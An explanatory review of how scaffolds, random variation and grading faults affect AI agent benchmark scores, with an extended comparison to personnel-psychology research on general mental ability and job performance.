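Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

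A scaffold changes the ranking of models only if it suits some better than others, as happened in ten scenarios from *AgencyBench* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in the benchmark's own. Kimi K2 Thinking did best in the benchmark's own scaffold and scored 12.8% lower in OpenAI's. Running every model in the same scaffold doesn't solve this problem, because that scaffold may still favour some of them.

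Other comparisons found much smaller effects. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon in Claude Code as in a very simple scaffold that takes one action at a time. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, than in METR's own. METR notes that people usually check in on agents in these products, whereas its tasks allow no human input. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points, although one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

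Agentic scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The largest residual in the earlier table of six Claude and Gemini models was 4 points, which is within that range.

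Scores on small tests vary even more. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 tau-bench tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 points, or four tasks. But another model scored 73% on one run and 87% on a repeat in the same scaffold, so some apparent scaffold effects may be luck.

### Separating models from scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much models, scaffolds and tasks each contribute to agentic scores. It uses 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and 13 from Harbor Index. HAL, introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), runs many of its models in more than one scaffold. HAL supplied 29,923 of the 30,859 attempts, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The paper counts a model run at different reasoning settings as separate models.

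Their method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of tests. It treats the log-odds of success on a task as a sum:

log-odds = average + model + scaffold + task + benchmark + combinations of these

The model-and-scaffold combination, for example, is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than we would expect from the two separately. Hardy and colleagues estimated the variance of each term and used it to calculate reliability:

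reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The scaffold's contribution to a score is signal for someone choosing a complete system, meaning a model in a particular scaffold. But for someone comparing the underlying models, a model's fit with one scaffold is noise, because it might disappear in another.

| HAL benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
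|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software issues) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (questions that require tools) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
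| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The benchmarks rank complete systems very reliably, but most rank models much less reliably. Adding similar tasks barely helps because it doesn't reduce the noise from scaffolds, and even an unlimited number would raise reliability by at most 0.10. Testing each model in more scaffolds would help much more. Using four scaffolds instead of one for every model on GAIA would raise reliability from about a third to two-thirds, according to a simple calculation from the published variance estimates.

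Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly models would rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. The models are also fairly similar, and this restriction of range lowers reliability even on a good benchmark.

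Rankings are more dependable than exact scores. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to predict agents' full results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. With the best selection methods, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed at 0.90 or above, even for agents in unfamiliar scaffolds. In those scaffolds, the R² for exact scores fell from 0.90 to 0.65. This makes it harder to identify models that depart from a general index, because residuals are calculated from exact scores.

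#### A fault in the airline benchmark

Some of the difference between scaffolds comes from a grading error. Tau-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that HAL's general-purpose scaffold often finished without formally ending the conversation, so the benchmark graded only 51% of the scaffold's conversations and recorded the rest as failures.

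On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, this scaffold scored 13 points below one written for the benchmark. The gap disappeared when Liu graded the missing conversations. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault, but the archived scores haven't changed. The fault therefore probably makes scaffolds look more important than they are in Hardy and colleagues' results for this benchmark. Their data also include a third airline scaffold whose results HAL had withdrawn because its worked examples included test tasks.

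### What agentic benchmarks have in common

If agentic benchmarks measure something in common, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others after we account for scaffolds and task difficulty. Hardy and colleagues tested this by analysing all nine HAL benchmarks together and dividing the differences between models into a part that is the same on every benchmark and a part specific to each one.

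The shared part had a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.52 for the benchmark-specific part. Squaring these gives variances of 0.61 and 0.27, so the shared part is more than twice as large. It also means that models' underlying levels on two of these benchmarks should correlate at about

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27) = 0.69

The shared part accounts for only 3.2% of the total variance in whether attempts succeed, and the benchmark-specific part for only 1.5%. Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks account for about 60%, but they affect all models alike and so don't change the ranking.

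This is good evidence that agentic tasks share a common factor, although its size is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the two standard deviations, 0.52 to 1.07 and 0.12 to 0.80, overlap. As in the component analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the common factor could be general capability, because the data include only agentic tests.

Pooling benchmarks is worthwhile because they share a common factor. For ranking models across different kinds of agentic work, a single benchmark has a projected reliability of about 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75, because strengths specific to one benchmark partly average out. By the same variance estimates, about two-thirds of the remaining noise comes from the fit between models and scaffolds. Pooling about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for around $8,000, compared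 with more than $47,000 for the full set.

#### Predicting four other benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues then checked whether the shared part predicted models' rankings on four agentic benchmarks that they had left out of the estimate. HAL includes smaller or older versions of two of them, SWE-bench Verified and tau²-bench, so they removed the related HAL benchmark before making each of those comparisons. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

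| Benchmark | Models | Plain average of HAL scores | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| BFCL v4 (tool use) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.79 |

On average, the shared part put about 89% of pairs in the right order, compared with 73% for the plain average. The shared part did better on all four benchmarks, but the samples are very small and none of the differences is statistically conclusive. On tau²-bench, for example, the difference between 0.33 and 0.87 comes from getting 14 of 15 pairs right instead of 10.

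The plain average is also easy to beat. Only nine of the 54 models had results on every HAL benchmark, so a model that HAL tested on harder benchmarks would get a lower average. Some of the improvement probably comes from correcting for this. A more informative comparison would use the ECI to predict the same four rankings. If the ECI did as well as the shared part, there would be less reason to think that agentic benchmarks have their own common factor.

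### How unreliable scores weaken correlations

Noise in a test weakens its correlation with other tests, an effect called attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose that general capability and agentic skill have a true correlation of 0.95. We measure general capability with a reliability of 0.95 and agentic skill with a single benchmark, whose reliability is 0.44. The observed correlation will be

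0.95 × √(0.95 × 0.44) = 0.61

Unreliable scores can hide a strong dependence on general capability. Here, general capability accounts for 90% of the variance in agentic skill, but the observed correlation of 0.61 would suggest only 37%. Using nine benchmarks, with a reliability of 0.75, would raise the observed correlation to 0.80.

Something similar may be happening among the HAL benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between pairs of them is only 0.22, and four of the 36 pairs correlate negatively, so the raw scores don't form a positive manifold. If scores are roughly normal, a tau of 0.22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.34. The attenuation formula predicts a similar average observed correlation, about 0.31, from a true correlation of 0.69 and the model reliabilities in the table above. The two figures come from the same data, so the match isn't independent confirmation,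 but it suggests that noise and scaffolds could be enough to make these benchmarks look almost unrelated.

Running the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, as Spearman did with his schoolchildren, is risky when reliabilities are low or uncertain. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests of self-control with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Agentic benchmarks with reliabilities as uncertain as HAL's could give equally misleading results. Testing models in several scaffolds and on several benchmarks would be safer, because the correction could then be small.

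### From standard scaffolds to deployed agents

The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated. Two agentic benchmarks that use the same scaffold, as in Zhu's data, violate this assumption because how well a model works with the scaffold affects both scores and raises the correlation between them. Hardy and colleagues' estimates suggest that the effect is modest, since a model's fit with a scaffold has a variance of 0.13 across benchmarks, about a fifth of the 0.61 for the shared differences between models.

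A larger problem arises when people apply results from a standard scaffold to deployed agents, which run in many different ones. Suppose that general capability correlates at 0.80 with scores on one benchmark when every model uses the same scaffold. If each model instead ran in a different scaffold, chosen without regard to its capability, the differences between scaffolds would make the variance in scores about 1.8 times as large, by Hardy and colleagues' estimates. This would lower the correlation to 0.80 / √1.8, or about 0.60. A general index that predicts agentic scores well in a controlled comparison could therefore be much less useful for choosing between finished products.

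The actual drop could be much smaller. Companies don't choose scaffolds at random, and those with the best models may also build the best scaffolds. The estimate of how much scaffolds differ is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation from 0.06 to 1.74. The SWE-bench Verified results that came after Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts also suggest that scaffolds may matter less for newer models.

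Epoch AI recommends using standard scaffolds to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best agents can do. To learn whether general capability predicts performance in both setups, researchers would need to run the same models both ways and compare how strongly each set of scores correlates with general capability.

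## Human intelligence and job performance as an analogy

Employers face a similar problem to someone choosing an agent. They want to know how well applicants will do a job, but many of the tests they can use involve none of its tasks. Personnel psychologists have studied since the early twentieth century how well such tests predict performance. They call a test's correlation with later performance its validity. The closest human equivalent of the general capability factor is general mental ability, which is what tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and similar skills have in common.

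Ilić and Gignac compare the general factor in models with general intelligence in people, as does Krakauer, but none of them test whether the factor in models predicts performance at work. Zhu's study of economically valuable tasks is closer to personnel research.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 19 ways of choosing employees and put the validity of general mental ability at 0.51. That figure is for jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work, which made up 62% of jobs in the US economy. It comes from John Hunter's analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a US government test. Hunter and Hunter published the best-known version of that analysis in 1984. Their average across all jobs was 0.45, according to Salgado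 and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*.

### Simple and complex jobs

Hunter found that general ability predicted performance better in more complex jobs. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later checked his results and added 264 newer studies. The next table combines Schmidt and Hunter's figures with the panel's, which come from *GATB Validities*, a chapter of its 1989 report:

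| Kind of job | Older studies, corrected by Hunter | Older studies, uncorrected | Newer studies, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Hunter's corrections nearly doubled most of the correlations. The older studies show the effect of job complexity even without those corrections, but the newer studies hardly show it. The newer figures for professional and unskilled jobs come from only 630 and 200 workers, but the other three come from thousands, and complex technical jobs have the lowest correlation. The panel looked for reasons the correlations had fallen, such as changes in the jobs studied or in how researchers measured performance, but found no convincing one.

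Salgado and Moscoso went back to the original technical reports and again found that validity rose with job complexity, from 0.32 in low-complexity jobs to 0.44 in medium and 0.50 in high. However, the panel had no written reports for the newer studies, so many of them may be missing from this analysis too.

If the same pattern held for models, general capability would predict success better on complicated agentic tasks than on simple ones. The fairly low loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found for agentic benchmarks don't support this. A better test would compare short and long agentic tasks from the same suite, leaving out tasks that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails.

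### The dispute over range corrections

Hunter made two corrections. The first was for unreliable measures of performance, mostly supervisors' ratings, which he assumed had a reliability of 0.60. For medium-complexity jobs, this raises the correlation from 0.27 to 0.27 / √0.60, or 0.35.

The second correction was for restriction of range. Employers don't hire everyone who applies, so employees probably differ less in ability than applicants do. Running the restriction-of-range formula in reverse estimates what the correlation would be among all applicants. The answer depends heavily on how much narrower the employees' range is:

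| Standard deviation of employees' ability, relative to applicants' | Estimated validity |
|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.67 (Hunter's average) | 0.49 |

The last row is close to the published 0.51. To get his ratio, Hunter assumed that applicants for any job were as varied as the whole workforce. The panel rejected this assumption because people with little schooling rarely apply for management jobs and graduates rarely apply for minimum-wage ones. It made no correction for range and assumed more reliable ratings (0.80). It estimated the average validity at about 0.30, with about 90% of jobs between 0.20 and 0.40.

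*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains in less technical terms another objection that Sackett and others raised in 2022. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. About 80% of studies are concurrent, but the evidence on restricted range comes from predictive studies, because only those include applicant data.

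Concurrent studies should usually have little range restriction, since the employer didn't use the test to hire anyone. The restriction would be large only if the employer had hired a small fraction of applicants using another method that correlated very strongly with the test. Sackett and colleagues object to using one large correction for both kinds of study, but they don't dispute the formula. Without that correction, their estimate for general mental ability is 0.31, below structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40).

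#### The replies

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but think they are too rare to affect the averages much.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that making no correction amounts to assuming no restriction. It notes that the ratio is typically around 0.7 for cognitive tests and 0.9 for personality tests, so one rule shouldn't cover both. It proposes estimating the applicants' range from national norms for the test, reduced somewhat because applicants for a single job vary less than applicants in general.

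They also note that predictive and concurrent studies find similar uncorrected correlations, and the 1989 panel likewise found no consistent difference. This is evidence against the idea that predictive studies have much more restriction than concurrent ones. But it doesn't show how much restriction either kind has, and both could have little. The panel didn't know whether employers in the studies labelled "predictive" had used the GATB to hire people.

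The choice of correction can't explain all of the decline. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Even Hunter's original corrections would raise 0.16 to only about 0.30. Sackett and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the analysis, mention the decline of manufacturing jobs and the growth of teamwork as possible reasons. Employers may now count cooperation as part of good performance, and general ability predicts cooperation less well than it predicts individual output.

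Corrections for models, such as those in the AgentVQA comparison, have the same problem because the true ratio is unknown. The relevant correlation also depends on the question. A researcher asking whether agentic skill depends on general capability needs the correlation across a wide range of models, but a company with a shortlist of leading models needs the correlation within that shortlist.

### What counts as good performance

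The size of the correlation also depends on how researchers measure performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure because they reflect office politics and how much of the work the supervisor sees. Using some of Hunter's other data, they found an average correlation of 0.49 between general ability and hands-on tests of job tasks, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Neither figure includes a correction for range restriction.

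The gap was even wider in the US Army's Project A, a large study of soldiers, where general ability correlated at 0.63 with technical proficiency and 0.15 with a factor based on ratings. But the proficiency scores included written tests of job knowledge, which probably favoured people who do well on written tests.

Objective measures don't always give higher correlations. For medium-complexity jobs, Salgado and Moscoso estimated a validity of 0.55 for work samples and 0.44 for supervisors' ratings, but only 0.37 for production records. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance over a longer period. A soldier who repairs a radio while an observer fills in a checklist is probably close to maximum performance. Months of production records also depend on how hard someone usually works. Cucina and Hayes doubt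 that the hands-on tests measure only maximum performance, because personality predicted proficiency in Project A slightly better than it predicted ratings.

Agentic benchmarks have well-defined tasks, so they are much more like the radio repair than like a supervisor's rating. The strong correlations between general scores and agentic benchmarks are therefore comparable to the higher human figures, and general scores may predict everyday work less well. METR's time horizons differ greatly from those Naam reported for work inside OpenAI and Google, which suggests that models' benchmark results can also be a poor guide to ordinary work.

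### Specific abilities

*Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* summarises earlier studies of work and training as finding that specific abilities often add little or nothing to predictions of performance once general ability is known. One of these studies, by Ree, Earles and Teachout in 1994, was subtitled "Not much more than g", where g stands for general ability. If this holds for accountants, knowing that one of two people with the same general ability is better at arithmetic and the other is better with words would help little, if at all, in predicting which will be the better accountant.

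Zhu found something similar for models. Using three factors instead of a plain average raised the correlation with economic benchmarks only from 0.88 to 0.90.

Specific abilities can matter more than general ability when a job depends on something that general tests don't measure. In the older GATB studies of unskilled jobs, such as feeding machines, performance correlated at 0.35 with tests of coordination and dexterity but at only 0.14 with general ability. The difference almost disappeared in the newer studies (0.21 and 0.19), although these included only 200 workers. Computer use may be similar for models, because a test of graduate-level science doesn't measure how accurately a model clicks.

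### Job knowledge and practice

General ability seems to improve job performance mainly by helping people learn the job. Schmidt and Hunter describe research, including their 1986 study with Outerbridge, that separated ability's direct effect on performance from its effect through job knowledge. In non-supervisory jobs, the direct effect was about 20% as large as the effect through knowledge, so about five-sixths of the total effect came through knowledge. In supervisory jobs, about two-thirds of the total effect came through knowledge.

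Their figures for hiring seem to conflict with this. Among applicants, general ability and job knowledge correlate at 0.48. The best combination for predicting performance gives ability a weight of 0.36 and knowledge 0.31, so ability still matters a good deal among applicants with equal job knowledge. This is probably because a test at hiring measures only what applicants have learned so far, while general ability also predicts how much they will learn later. The two sets of figures also use different corrections, so they aren't fully comparable.

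Experience helps most in the early years of a job. Among employees with up to five years in a job, experience correlated at 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with scores on work samples. After five years, more experience made little difference.

A deployed model usually doesn't learn a job this way, because its weights don't change as it completes tasks. Its scaffold can save notes, but most of the learning happens earlier, during training. The human finding is therefore most relevant to training. It suggests that a more capable base model would learn more from the same agentic training, and that a capable model without such training would resemble a bright applicant with no experience. One example is the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, which at first lacked practice with tools. Researchers could test the idea properly by giving several base models identical agentic training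 and checking whether those with higher general scores improve more.

### What conscientiousness adds

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and hard-working, predicts performance less well than general ability does. Schmidt and Hunter put its validity at 0.31. But it doesn't correlate with general ability, so it provides entirely new information, and the two together reach

√(0.51² + 0.31²) = 0.60

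Conscientious employees also learn more about their jobs than others of the same ability, probably because they put in more effort. With Sackett and colleagues' lower estimates of 0.31 for ability and 0.21 for conscientiousness, the same calculation gives 0.37. The absolute gain is smaller, but in both cases adding conscientiousness improves the prediction by about a fifth.

The lower estimates also reduce how much general ability adds to other information. Sackett and colleagues combined six methods: an ability test, a conscientiousness test, an integrity test, a structured interview, questions about past experiences and a test of judgement in work situations. Dropping the ability test reduced the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. For models, we could similarly measure how much a general index improves predictions when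 we already have results from several agentic tests.

Traits and test scores are more closely related in models than in people, so a second measure is likely to add less to predictions of models' performance. Zhao and colleagues linked success to planfulness, which is more common in newer models. Because newer models also tend to be more capable, planfulness probably overlaps with general capability in a way that conscientiousness doesn't overlap with intelligence in people.

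How much a work sample adds to an ability test depends on how closely the two are correlated. In Schmidt and Hunter's data, work samples have a validity of 0.54 and a correlation of 0.38 with general ability. Adding a work sample to an ability test raises the validity from 0.51 to 0.63. If the two tests correlated at 0.80, as general and agentic benchmarks may do across a wide range of models, the combined validity would be only 0.56. An agentic test should add more when a buyer compares leading models, because their general and agentic scores are less closely correlated.

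### How models differ from employees

Personnel psychologists also had trouble with small samples. Until the late 1970s, many believed that a test's validity depended on subtle differences between workplaces, because studies of apparently identical jobs kept giving different results. Most studies had only 40 to 70 employees, and Schmidt and Hunter explain that combining them showed that most of the variation in results came from chance and other statistical artefacts.

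AI researchers can't solve the problem as easily, because a new benchmark usually tests many of the same models as the last one, while a new study of employees usually brings new people. Combining twenty studies of the same thirty models would reduce the noise from individual benchmarks, but the sample would still be only thirty models. Ten Claude models also provide less information than ten unrelated people would, because they have so much in common.

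Developers also train their models for the tests, including the agentic benchmarks that researchers want to predict. People can prepare for hiring tests too, and Sackett and colleagues note that practice improves scores on work samples and knowledge tests more readily than it improves general ability. But an employer can usually assume that applicants haven't rehearsed the job performance that supervisors will later rate. For models, the correlation between general and agentic scores depends partly on which tests each developer has chosen to train for.

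Differences between workplaces also seem to matter less for people than differences between scaffolds do for models. When the National Academy of Sciences panel calculated validity separately for each employer, the average was essentially the same as when it pooled employees from different employers. By contrast, Hardy and colleagues' estimates imply that running each model in a different scaffold could considerably weaken the correlation between general capability and agentic scores.

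Finally, a company can run many copies of the same model. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 and a company hires a hundred people who score one standard deviation above average. On average, they should perform half a standard deviation better than the average applicant would have. Individual performance would vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of 0.87, but these differences mostly cancel out across the group, so the standard deviation for the average of all hundred is only 0.09.

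If the company instead uses the same kind of test to choose one model and runs a hundred copies, luck on individual tasks still averages out, but every copy has the same strengths and weaknesses. The standard deviation stays at 0.87, so a model that is worse than its general score predicts will be worse in all hundred copies. Trying a model on the company's own tasks first is therefore especially worthwhile. It is also easier than trying out a job applicant, because the company can repeat the same task many times with a fresh copy that doesn't remember earlier attempts.
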